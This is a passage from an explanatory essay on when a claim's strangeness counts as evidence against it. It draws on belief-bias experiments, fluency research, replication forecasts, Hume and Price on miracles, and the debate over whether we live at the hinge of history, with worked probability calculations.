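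The gap was zero in Evans and colleagues' experiment, and a change of threshold alone wouldn't reduce it that far. But each student judged only one argument of each kind, and 24 students are too few to show that the real gap was zero.

To test the idea, researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer. Counting only the "very sure" answers as acceptances gives a strict threshold, and counting the hesitant ones too gives a looser one. Researchers then plot how many valid and invalid arguments people accept at each threshold. If the results for believable and unbelievable arguments fall on the same curve, only the threshold differs between them. Dube and colleagues found this for syllogisms in a 2010 paper. Klauer and colleagues had earlier also rejected the simple comparison of percentages, but still found that belief affected reasoning. Klauer and Kellen published a critique of the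 2010 paper, and Dube and colleagues replied.

Dube and colleagues had pooled answers from different people and problems, which can distort the curves. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allows for such differences. In general, believability did not change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, as Dube and colleagues had said. But in the studies that measured reasoning ability, the effect of belief on people's reasoning varied with that ability. The threshold account therefore describes the average well but may be wrong about particular people.

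*Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* examined "if... then" arguments, such as ones that start from the premise that petrol prices will rise if oil prices do. Believability again shifted the threshold for accepting an argument but did not affect accuracy. However, the results fell on a straight line, while those for syllogisms had followed a curve, so a model based on bell curves may not be the right one for these arguments.

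If the threshold account is broadly right, people who find a conclusion hard to believe can still tell a good argument for it from a bad one, but they want the argument to look stronger before they accept it. It is unclear how much stronger it would have to look for a bizarre conclusion. The "unbelievable" conclusions in Evans and colleagues' first experiment were merely doubtful, since other people had rated them between 2.75 and 3.81 on a scale from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable).

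## When is strangeness a sign that a claim is false?

It makes sense to want a stronger argument for a conclusion that sounds wrong if claims that sound wrong usually are wrong. Whether they are depends on the subject. Psychologists use "cue validity" to mean how well a cue, such as ease of processing, indicates whether a claim is true in a given environment. The same feeling can have high validity in one environment and almost none in another.

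### Most of what people hear is true

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defend ease of processing as a guide to truth. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs more often than chance would. The person doesn't have to know why the process works.

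In one study, students judged whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students who knew both cities. Newspapers write more about large cities, so having heard of a city is a fair sign that it is large. But the same kind of cue can mislead. People hear far more about homicide than about stomach cancer, although stomach cancer killed about five times as many people when researchers compared the two.

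Reber and Unkelbach apply this reasoning to statements a person has encountered before. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. Ease then cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the chance that a familiar statement is true equals the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above half, believing familiar statements is more accurate than guessing.

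Some researchers give reasons to think that a high share of the claims people hear are true, though they have not measured it directly. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and countless wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. People also mostly say what they believe. One study of cancer information found errors in less than 2% of what it checked, both on Wikipedia and in a professional database. Advertising and political campaigns are exceptions, and people may remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a source they didn't trust.

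People can beat chance, though, and still be right less often than if they believed every familiar statement. Suppose 90% of familiar statements are true, and people believe 60% of them and reject the rest, without being able to tell which are true. They are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. If they believed every familiar statement, they would be right 90% of the time.

The argument also covers only familiar statements. Reber and Unkelbach say that it does not justify disbelieving new ones, since that would depend on how many of them are false. A chemistry textbook, for example, contains hundreds of statements that are new to a student, and nearly all of them are true.

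A reviewer of their paper considered all possible statements, including those a person has never encountered, and supposed that one in 1,000 is true. The reviewer also supposed that a third of true statements are easy to process, compared with one in 1,000 false ones. An easy statement then has about a 25% chance of being true, which is low but far above the one in 1,000 chance for statements overall.

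In the same made-up figures, two thirds of true statements and 99.9% of false ones are hard to process, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2/3. Difficulty therefore lowers the odds that a statement is true by only a third, whereas ease multiplies them by 333. Unfamiliarity can be weak evidence against a claim even when familiarity is strong evidence for it, because people have heard only a fraction of what is true.

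### Comparing false claims with true ones

Strangeness is evidence against a claim only if false claims feel strange more often than true ones do. It isn't enough that most false claims feel strange, because most true ones might too. The figures in this table are invented, and both columns start from even odds.

| | Everyday claims | Claims about the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that feel strange | 60% | 90% |
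| True claims that feel strange | 20% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of the feeling | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Chance that a strange claim is true | 25% | 44% |

Suppose 100 claims are false and 100 are true. At the rates in the first column, 60 of the false claims and 20 of the true ones would feel strange, so 75% of the strange claims would be false. At the rates in the second column, 90 of the false claims and 70 of the true ones would feel strange, so only about 56% of the strange claims would be false. Strangeness is therefore much weaker evidence of falsehood in the second column, even though more of the false claims feel strange there.

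People who argue about the heuristic often mention only one of the two relevant rates: how often people laugh at true ideas and how often they laugh at false ones. Critics list true ideas that people once laughed at, while defenders list nonsense that people Laughed at rightly. A commenter under *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. We can't tell from either list how strongly ridicule should count as evidence against an idea.

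### Do surprising findings fail more often?

To estimate both rates, researchers need a set of claims that were later checked, such as published experiments that others tried to repeat. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally reported a positive result, 35 did so again. Original results rated as more surprising replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.244. The strength of the original statistical evidence was a somewhat better predictor, with correlations of −0.327 for the P value and 0.304 for the size of the effect.

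We can roughly convert this correlation into a likelihood ratio by imagining the results split into a more surprising half and a less surprising half. A correlation of that size would mean that about 24% of the more surprising half replicated, against 48% of the less surprising half. The more surprising half would then contain 34% of the successes and 59% of the failures, so being in that half would multiply a result's odds of replicating by about 0.57.

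Some of this correlation may have little to do with the accuracy of people's feelings. Only 25% of the findings in social psychology replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology, and if social findings also tend to be more surprising, the difference between the fields could produce part of the correlation. Journals may also accept surprising results on weaker evidence, in which case published surprises would fail to replicate more often even if surprising hypotheses were as likely to be true as dull ones. A failed replication also doesn't prove a finding false, and the Open Science Collaboration said it had not shown any of the effects to be false.

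In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested intuition more directly by asking 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether each of 27 prominent findings would replicate. The predictions were right 59% of the time, and 67% when participants also learned how strong the original evidence was. If people were equally good at spotting successes and failures, a layperson's prediction that a finding will fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.41/0.59, or about 0.7.

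Some findings seem ridiculous only in hindsight. An article from the British Psychological Society describes a study on the effects of looking at a statue, whose lead author called it "outright silly" after it failed to replicate. Participants in Hoogeveen and colleagues' study had to make their predictions without that hindsight.

More recent projects report higher accuracy. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of 164 papers replicated, so someone who always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that two groups of human forecasters in the same programme were right 76% and 78% of the time, by whichever measure of accuracy favoured them most. One group discussed each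 claim in a structured way and the other traded on a prediction market. The forecasters may have started from a feeling of surprise, but they then considered the claims carefully.

The same gap appears in a smaller project on 28 classic findings. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that replication outcomes correlated 0.43 with market prices but only 0.26 with average survey answers. The survey correlation is compatible with no relationship.

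Expertise may not matter much for judging whether claims about human behaviour will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and experienced judges both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them. This may be because everyone has a lifetime's experience of how people behave. Laypeople have no such experience of fusion reactors, so their surprise at a claim about one is probably weaker evidence that the claim is false.

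Taken at face value, these results justify dividing the odds on a surprising finding by about 1.4 to 1.8. People usually mean a much larger reduction when they call something absurd. A bizarre claim might deserve a larger reduction, since every finding in these studies had seemed credible enough for a scientist to write up.

### Where reasons run out

Few claims have a record of replications, so people usually have to decide without one how far to trust the feeling that a claim is absurd. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander says that someone who questions no assumptions is a bigot, but that someone who tries to question all of them will never finish. He argues that any chain of reasons ends at a claim that it would be absurd to deny, which implies that people have to trust the feeling at some point.

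He proposes stopping at the first premise that everyone in a discussion would find it absurd to deny. A writer whose readers already think Neom is absurd can just say so, but if some of them disagree, the writer should work out what the city would cost and see whether they accept that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else.

Alexander learned why this matters when a friend recommended a book of studies that supposedly proved ESP. He looked for rebuttals and found people who called ESP absurd and its believers morons, which didn't help a reader judge whether ESP was absurd.

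The rule works for persuasion, but a whole group can share a mistake. Alexander worries that people who already doubt Neom will treat his post as more evidence, even though his opinion rests on the same first impression as theirs.

The regress is also a weaker reason to trust first impressions than it seems. Each step back replaces one judgment of absurdity with another, and the new one may be more reliable. Nobody has seen a building like the one planned for Neom, so people have only poor comparisons for judging whether it is feasible. They know much more about whether thousands of builders could keep a revolutionary method secret. Looking into a claim can therefore improve a person's judgment even though every premise remains open to some doubt.

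### Being surer of the conclusion than of the premises

The philosopher G. E. Moore defended common sense in a related way. A sceptic may argue that people can't rule out that they are dreaming, and that anyone who can't rule this out doesn't know that they have hands. Moore held up his hands as proof of a world outside the mind. He was surer that he knew he had hands than he was of the sceptic's premises, so he concluded that one of the premises must be wrong. Unlike the students in the belief-bias experiments, he had not agreed to assume that the premises were true.

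A little arithmetic shows when this reply works. Let q be the probability a person gives to all the premises being true before noticing where they lead, and suppose the person had thought the premises unrelated to the conclusion. A valid argument rules out one combination, true premises with a false conclusion. This removes a share q of the ways in which the conclusion could be false and none of the ways in which it could be true, so:

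odds on the conclusion after the argument = odds before × 1/(1 − q)

Two independent premises that each seem 90% likely give a q of 0.81, so the argument multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 5.3. That should raise a prior probability of 20% to 57%, but a prior of one in 1,000 only to about one in 190. Someone who started at one in 1,000 should therefore be almost certain that at least one premise is false, even if they don't know which.

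A person can find every premise of an argument plausible, see that the argument is valid, and still reasonably reject its conclusion. But they need a good reason to have considered the conclusion very unlikely before hearing the argument. G. E. Moore had as much evidence that he had hands as anyone has for anything. A person who calls a forecast for the year 2100 absurd has no comparable evidence, and may be sure it is false only because they have never heard such a forecast before.

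Philosophers disagree about how widely Moore's reply applies. In 2005 Thomas Kelly argued that people should keep their judgments about particular cases and give up general principles that conflict with them. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes both this view and the Moorean idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) also argues that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails.

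Moore's reply could also become an excuse never to change one's mind. A later essay by Kelly, summarised in Kelly's *Online Papers*, considers how such replies fit with the ideal of following an argument where it leads. In the formula, the factor grows without limit as q approaches 1, so sufficiently secure premises should overcome any finite odds. This suggests testing whether someone can name premises that would change their mind. If they can't, they aren't weighing the conclusion against the premises.

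### Three cases where the heuristic fails

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky uses three kinds of case to distinguish a useful heuristic from a bias. In the first, known laws determine the answer. Anyone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation over the impression that things don't fall upward. Yudkowsky also gives the example of the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares while promising that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. His accusers called the promise absurd.

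A sense of absurdity is a useful check on a calculation because calculations can contain mistakes. An engineer who calculates that a party balloon can lift a car should recheck the arithmetic. The impression adds nothing if the calculation already accounts for everything the impression is based on. One commenter suggested that people who are bad at abstract reasoning will trust it less and prefer surface impressions. That may be the right choice for them. An investor in 1913 who couldn't follow the physics of radio had little to go on except how the promise sounded and how often promoters lie.

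Yudkowsky's second case extends the first to other abstract evidence, such as statistics. His example is people who can't accept studies in which extra spending on medicine brought no net benefit, because they think it's obvious that medicine cures. Some extra doubt about a surprising study is reasonable, since surprising findings do seem to replicate less often. But people are biased if they reject a finding just because it surprises them, however many good studies support it.

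In the third case, the surface regularities behind the feeling don't last. Yudkowsky thinks the future is usually absurd by present standards because too many of those regularities change over fifty years. He concludes that in recent centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. In the invented figures for the distant future, the feeling is still weak evidence, but he claims that in practice it has been worse than no evidence.

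A commenter objected that Yudkowsky was thinking of things that seemed absurd and then happened, which are a highly selected sample. Such cases show that true predictions often sound absurd, but not how often false ones do. Another asked which features of the world stay stable and for how long, and thought there was too little research on this to support such a strong statement.

Yudkowsky thinks some things cannot happen. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, rejecting a perpetual motion machine today because it would break this law is much better justified than rejecting a machine because it looks unfamiliar.

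### When to stop and when to look further

Alexander thinks these cases help mainly when someone else has already supplied the facts that contradict a first impression. They don't tell a person thinking alone whether to look for such facts. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* ends with four suggestions, which he calls parts of "a mediocre answer".

The first is to practise making predictions and keep score. If events that a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing claims too soon. Scorekeeping quickly reveals gross overconfidence, but telling 1% from 2% takes hundreds of predictions. It also works better for next year's elections than for claims about the distant future, because the answers to distant questions arrive too late to learn from, and intuitions that are reliable over one year may not be reliable over fifty.

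Alexander also recommends listening to other people, though he dislikes the view that rationality is a social process, because it means leaving the work to others and hoping they are less lazy. Still, he thinks people are doing better than nearly everyone else if they reconsider when someone they trust asks them to and gives them the facts.

He suggests that people occasionally investigate a belief they are completely sure of. Most of these checks will find nothing, but if enough people do them, someone will happen to check a claim that everyone wrongly finds absurd and can tell the others.

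Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why a claim has come up. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because there is no reason to single out that number. Neom deserves more thought, because the Saudi government says it can be built and plans to spend $500 billion on it. To dismiss the project as absurd, Alexander has to explain why the Saudis would waste so much money. His explanation is a megalomaniac king and people who are afraid to disagree with him.

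The government's backing is evidence that the project can succeed only if the government would be less likely to back a hopeless one. If the king would announce the building whether or not it was hopeless, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the announcement should not change the odds we give the project.

Alexander admits that this is close to Bulverism, dismissing a view by explaining why people hold it instead of showing that it is wrong. He says he hates such arguments and that they always fail. They are easy to make, because almost everyone who promotes a new idea has something to gain from it. If someone has a motive for making a claim, their word may no longer support it, but the motive is not evidence that the claim is false. De Forest had shares to sell, which was a good reason to discount his promises but had no bearing on whether radio could carry a voice across the Atlantic.

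## How much evidence does a strange claim need?

People often respond to a surprising promise or report by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule turns this maxim into a number:

likelihood ratio needed = target odds / prior odds

A claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds, and of about 9,000 to become 90% likely. People agree that a lower prior calls for stronger evidence, but they disagree about how hard strong evidence is to find and how low the prior of a strange claim should be.

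### Hume on miracles

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume asked what testimony could show that a dead man had come back to life. He argued that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts, but experience has also taught us, without exception, that the dead stay dead. He concluded that we should believe the witness only if it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Hume thought no testimony to a miracle had ever met this standard, partly because people enjoy amazing each other.

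The maxim was not new. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, quotes an earlier critic of Christianity, Peter Annet, who wrote that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Earman calls this a platitude that both sides in the eighteenth-century debate accepted.

Hume also wrote that people readily reject a report that is somewhat unusual, but that the pleasure of wonder can make them more willing to believe one that is "utterly absurd and miraculous".

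Hume approved of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never experienced anything like it. The prince was wrong, and Earman thinks he had relevant evidence beyond his experience of water. He would have known that cooling turns steam to water and hardens molten metal. That is a reason not to set an extremely low prior on water hardening too, though it doesn't show that water can.

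### Price and the lottery

Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, replied to Hume in a dissertation that Earman reprints. Price pointed out that people constantly believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony, and are right to. For example, the odds against any particular lottery result are enormous until someone reports it. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three about uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets. If it reports nine such events, about six happened. A reader who rejects all nine reports because such events are rarer than false reports will be wrong about those six.

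Price concluded that a claim's improbability doesn't by itself weaken testimony for it. So if a witness is right nine times in ten and has no motive to deceive, he thought, anything they report is 90% likely to be true. This is correct for lotteries but not in general, as Earman shows with a calculation that goes back to the mathematician Laplace.

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a witness who misreports one draw in ten says that ticket 79 won. If ticket 79 did win, the chance of this report is 0.9. If another ticket won, the witness has to make a mistake and also pick 79 from the 999 wrong numbers, and the chance of that is 0.1/999, or about one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 8,991, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into 9 to 1, a 90% probability that ticket 79 won. Adding more tickets lowers the prior odds, but it lowers the chance of a mistaken report of 79 by the same factor,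 so the probability stays at 90%.

Now suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten says it was white. The prior odds are again 1 to 999. But the witness can only mistake a black ball for a white one, so the chance of a false report of white is 0.1 and the likelihood ratio is only 9. After the report, the ball has less than a 1% chance of being white.

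The cases differ in the second of these two factors:

P(report if the claim is false) = P(the source goes wrong) × P(it makes this claim, given that it goes wrong)

The lottery itself can behave like the urn if the witness has some reason to name 79, such as a bet on it. In this table the witness is always right 90% of the time:

| When wrong, the witness names 79 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that 79 won |
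|---|---|---|
| As often as any other wrong number | 8,991 | 90% |
| One time in ten | 90 | 8% |
| Every time | 9 | 0.9% |

Price knew about this exception. He said we would believe a report that number 1500 was drawn first in a lottery but hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally probable. Similarly, people who have bet on a number will doubt a report that it came up if the man telling them knows about the bet, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

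Strange claims are often harder to establish than lottery results because mistaken or dishonest people tend to make them. Someone who misjudges a light in the sky may well report an alien spacecraft, whereas misremembering a lottery draw is unlikely to produce the number 79 in particular. Earman thinks reports of miracles can resemble either the lottery or the urn, depending on the details.

### Strong evidence in everyday life

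In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu gives a modern version of Price's argument. Someone who has just heard Xu's name for the first time would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it is the name on Xu's driving licence. Before they heard it, the odds that a stranger had that name were at best 1 to a million. Hearing the name was therefore evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Xu accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but suggests that such evidence may be more common than people think.

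A name is like a lottery ticket in that someone who gives a false one has a huge number to choose from. One commenter said they would have been suspicious if Xu had claimed to be called Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. That name may be no rarer than other full names, but someone who is joking is more likely to pick it.

Another commenter pointed out that a source's errors limit how sure it can make us. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, checking licences can never make us more than 99.9% sure of who someone is. Evidence that makes an unlikely claim worth considering is therefore easier to find than evidence that makes a plausible claim nearly certain. A third commenter thought that truly extraordinary claims usually start with a probability far below one in a million, so even a ratio of 20 million might not be enough.

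*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives the example of someone who denies being evil. The denial has a likelihood ratio below 2, since an evil person would also deny it.

Even an honest and accurate report can be weak evidence if we hear only about successes. Suppose an experiment on telepathy gets a result that chance would produce once in 1,000 attempts. If it is the only attempt, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 1,000. But if 1,000 teams try and only successes are reported, there is a 63% chance that we will hear of at least one even if telepathy doesn't exist. The likelihood ratio for hearing that somebody succeeded is then at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6. To judge the result, we need to know how many teams tried.

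Additional independent witnesses strengthen the evidence for a claim because the likelihood ratios of their reports multiply. Seven witnesses with a ratio of 9 each give a combined ratio of about 4.8 million. Charles Babbage, who designed early computers, argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could outweigh the improbability of any miracle. Earman accepts the mathematics, but says he wouldn't believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them. He attributes the similarity of the reports to television and other media. If seven people got their story from the same film, their reports together provide little more evidence than one.

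### Counting strangeness twice

Suppose a listener gives a claim prior odds of 1 to 999 because it sounds bizarre. The listener then gets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the odds to 1,000 to 999, or a probability of about 50%. But the claim still sounds bizarre, so the listener divides the odds by three and ends up at about 25%.

The second reduction is a mistake because the listener already took the claim's strangeness into account, and the evidence had to overcome it to bring the claim to 50%. The claim may well still feel strange after the evidence arrives, but that feeling is not new information.

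Reducing the odds again can be right if the prior didn't already include the reason for doing so. A doctor might know that one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, get a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and then notice that something about the patient doesn't fit. The prior did not include that impression. If patients without the disease give the doctor this impression three times as often as patients with it, whatever the test result, the correct probability of disease is 25%.

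Under Hume's maxim, even if it would be a greater miracle for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened, we must still subtract the weaker side from the stronger. Earman objects that this is double counting, because comparing the two sides already takes both into account. On a more charitable reading, Hume was only describing that comparison clumsily, since he had no formula for it.

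People can also easily count a story's improbability twice, by giving it a low prior and then deciding that the witness must be lying because the story is so improbable. The prior already accounts for the improbability, so the likelihood ratio should fall only if there is a reason to expect this particular lie or mistake, such as a bet or the witness's love of attention.

### Is our own time exceptional?

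In a lottery, the number of tickets gives the prior, but for many strange claims people can't agree on one. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as the good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now rather than investing it. Some people believe the claim because they think humanity is passing through a brief period of unusual danger. Others believe it because they think a coming technology, probably AI, will let whoever controls it impose their values on the rest of history.

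MacAskill sets his prior for the claim that we are among the million most influential people ever by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If there will be a hundred trillion people, the prior is one in 100 million. If humanity settles the galaxy and there are a trillion trillion, it is one in a million trillion. Raising even the higher prior to one in ten takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. The case for the claim consists of informal arguments, and he doubts that these can be stronger evidence than a good trial, let alone three million times stronger.

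MacAskill calls the claim that we live at the most important time in history "fishy" as well as improbable. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe our eyes when we see one. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history may be reasoning badly. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, who told his ruler that their chance to unify the country was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

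This resembles Price's doubt about ticket number 1, since a person who reasons badly about history is quite likely to conclude that their own time is special. That is a good reason to give the arguments a low likelihood ratio. But someone who has already given them a ratio of 3 because informal reasoning is unreliable shouldn't reduce the odds again because the conclusion is fishy.

When MacAskill posted an early version online, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that the argument's conclusion depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is the wrong one. Some pivotal events, such as human extinction, can happen only once. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in any century, provided it hasn't happened already, then its chance of happening is 1% in the first century, 0.37% in the hundredth, and less than one in two million in the thousandth. Early centuries are much more likely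 to be pivotal, even though the calculation treats every century alike.

Since nobody knows the real chance per century, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure time in human lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule.

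MacAskill considers this proposal a red herring. He objects that Ord's prior would have made it very probable that the most influential people lived in the past. Laplace's rule does give only one chance in 2,001 that 2,000 centuries would pass without a pivotal event. MacAskill also objects that nobody would use such a prior for the funniest or most beautiful person in history. Ord replies that he wouldn't either, because one funny person doesn't prevent a funnier one from being born later. He thinks MacAskill's prior has its own absurd result, since it seems to rule out extinction in the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence.

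A person who can't decide between the two priors could use a mixture. If Ord's 5% gets a weight of one in ten and MacAskill's one in 100 million gets the rest, the combined prior is 0.5%, and a likelihood ratio of 22 would raise it to a probability of one in ten. The weight on Ord's prior should probably be lower, because it made the uneventful past so unlikely. But even with a weight of one in 200, a ratio of about 440 would be enough, while MacAskill's prior alone would require 10 million. The mixture is rough, since Ord's figure is for a pivotal event happening this century and MacAskill's is for a person being among the most influential. A century can be pivotal even if nobody alive can do much about it.

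Another reply, *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential*, argues that the strange thing is how early we live, not that early times might be influential. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the prior probability of being among the first 100 billion was one in ten trillion, and anyone who expects such a future has to accept that something this unlikely happened. If the million most influential people are all among those first 100 billion, knowing our place in history raises our chance of being one of them from one in a million trillion to one in 100,000, which would make a date of birth even stronger evidence than Xu's introduction.

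It remains to be shown that the most influential people live early. MacAskill agrees that two facts support this: humanity lives on a single planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. But he thinks these facts apply about equally to the next few centuries, and that people will become more influential as their knowledge grows. Mogensen's *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments against the claim and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

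One in 100 million and 5% differ by a factor of five million, yet both come from principles that sound reasonable. We can't judge which is closer to the truth by how astonishing a claim about our own time seems.

### When every alternative is strange

Strangeness counts against a claim only if the alternatives are less strange. Suppose one of three views must be true, and someone gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before considering how strange they are. If all three are equally strange and each probability is divided by 100, they return to 50%, 30% and 20% when rescaled to add up to 100%. If the third view is less strange and its probability is divided by only 10, it rises from 20% to 71% after rescaling.

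Karnofsky (2021), in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, thinks that people could develop the technology this century to expand rapidly through the galaxy, and so determine its future for tens of billions of years. He says he doubted this for years, probably mainly because it seemed so wild, but came to think that the alternatives are wild too. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he points out that even if the technology takes 100,000 years, we are still among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers another alternative, that we live in a computer simulation, and finds it hardly any less weird.

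The argument works well against someone who prefers the slow version because the fast one makes our time too special. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so both versions put us almost at the start of its settlement, and that strangeness is no reason to prefer the slow one. The claim that the expansion begins this century is still strange, though. There are 1,000 centuries in 100,000 years, so someone with no idea when in that period it will begin would give this one a 0.1% chance. Karnofsky treats the speed as a separate claim and supports it by arguing that growth could accelerate if machines copied the work people do.

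The view that humanity never spreads beyond the solar system fits the argument less well. It requires something to stop us permanently, which may be unlikely, but it doesn't give the present a special place in the history of the galaxy. Leaving out a dull alternative like this can change the result a lot. Suppose the wild views together start at 99% and the dull one at 1%. If we then divide the wild views' weight by 100 because they are wild, the dull one ends up at about 50%. Strangeness therefore cancels out only if the list of alternatives is complete and all of them are about equally strange.

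In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014), Schwitzgebel argues that common sense about the mind is probably incoherent, so any fully worked-out theory of the mind has to contradict it somewhere. His evidence, given in *Is Crazyism Obvious?* (2013), is that no philosopher has ever developed a thoroughly commonsensical theory. For example, he argues in a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World* that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. People who reject materialism may have to say instead that thoughts never cause actions, or that electrons have a trace of experience.

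The historical evidence could have another explanation, since philosophers may get little credit for a theory that agrees with what everyone thinks. And even if every theory is bizarre, some may be more bizarre than others. If our beliefs about the mind can't all be true, one theory might contradict a single belief we hardly care about, while another contradicts five we hold firmly.

A greater difference from common sense might still be weak evidence against a theory. If our common-sense beliefs about the mind contradict each other, some of them are false, so a conflict with them counts for less than a conflict with the fact that dropped objects fall. But removing the objection that a theory is bizarre doesn't make the theory likely. Schwitzgebel thinks we have no compelling reason to believe any of the bizarre options. If there are ten competing options, all equally strange and equally well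 supported, each has at most a 10% chance of being true.

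## How have predictions dismissed as absurd turned out?

One way to set the prior for a strange prediction is to check how often strange predictions have come true. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky wrote that over the last few centuries the heuristic had "done worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, so for a yes-or-no question it means always saying 50%.

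The commenter who objected that Yudkowsky's cases were selected because they came true also remembered a list, written in 1900, of predictions for the twentieth century. About half, by the commenter's recollection, had come out right or nearly right. The commenter thought the absurdity heuristic did "a fair bit better than maximum entropy". The list can't show how well the heuristic works, because we don't know which of its predictions sounded absurd in 1900.

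### How often would absurd predictions have to come true?

The logarithmic score makes Yudkowsky's claim precise. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened, so a confident mistake lowers it far more than a confident correct prediction raises it.

Suppose a sceptic gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance, while an agnostic always says 50%. Each time a prediction comes true, the sceptic falls behind by a factor of 0.5/0.01, or 50. Each time one fails, the sceptic gains a factor of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. It takes 5.7 failures to make up for one success, so the sceptic does worse overall only if more than about 15% of the predictions come true. If the sceptic gives each prediction a probability p, the threshold is:

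threshold = ln(2(1 − p)) / ln((1 − p)/p)

| Probability the sceptic gives each prediction | Share that must come true for the agnostic to do better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| One in a million | 5% |

It is easy to predict better than the agnostic. If 5% of the predictions come true, the sceptic who gives each a 1% chance does better than the agnostic, but someone who gives each a 5% chance does better than both.

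An agnostic also needn't say 50%. If a prediction describes one of ten futures that seem equally possible, an agnostic would give it 10%. A sceptic who says 1% then does worse than this agnostic if more than 4% of such predictions come true. If the true share were 8%, Yudkowsky would be right about an agnostic who says 10% but wrong about one who says 50%.

### Reviews of old forecasts

Applying these thresholds requires a list of predictions that people called absurd at the time, including those since forgotten. Nobody seems to have compiled one. The nearest substitutes are reviews of long-range forecasts in general.

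In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for reviews of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, commissioned another, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that said automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so a high score might only mean that they had made easy predictions. Muehlhauser also noticed that most people who argue about long-range forecasting just list a few forecasts that look brilliant or foolish in hindsight.

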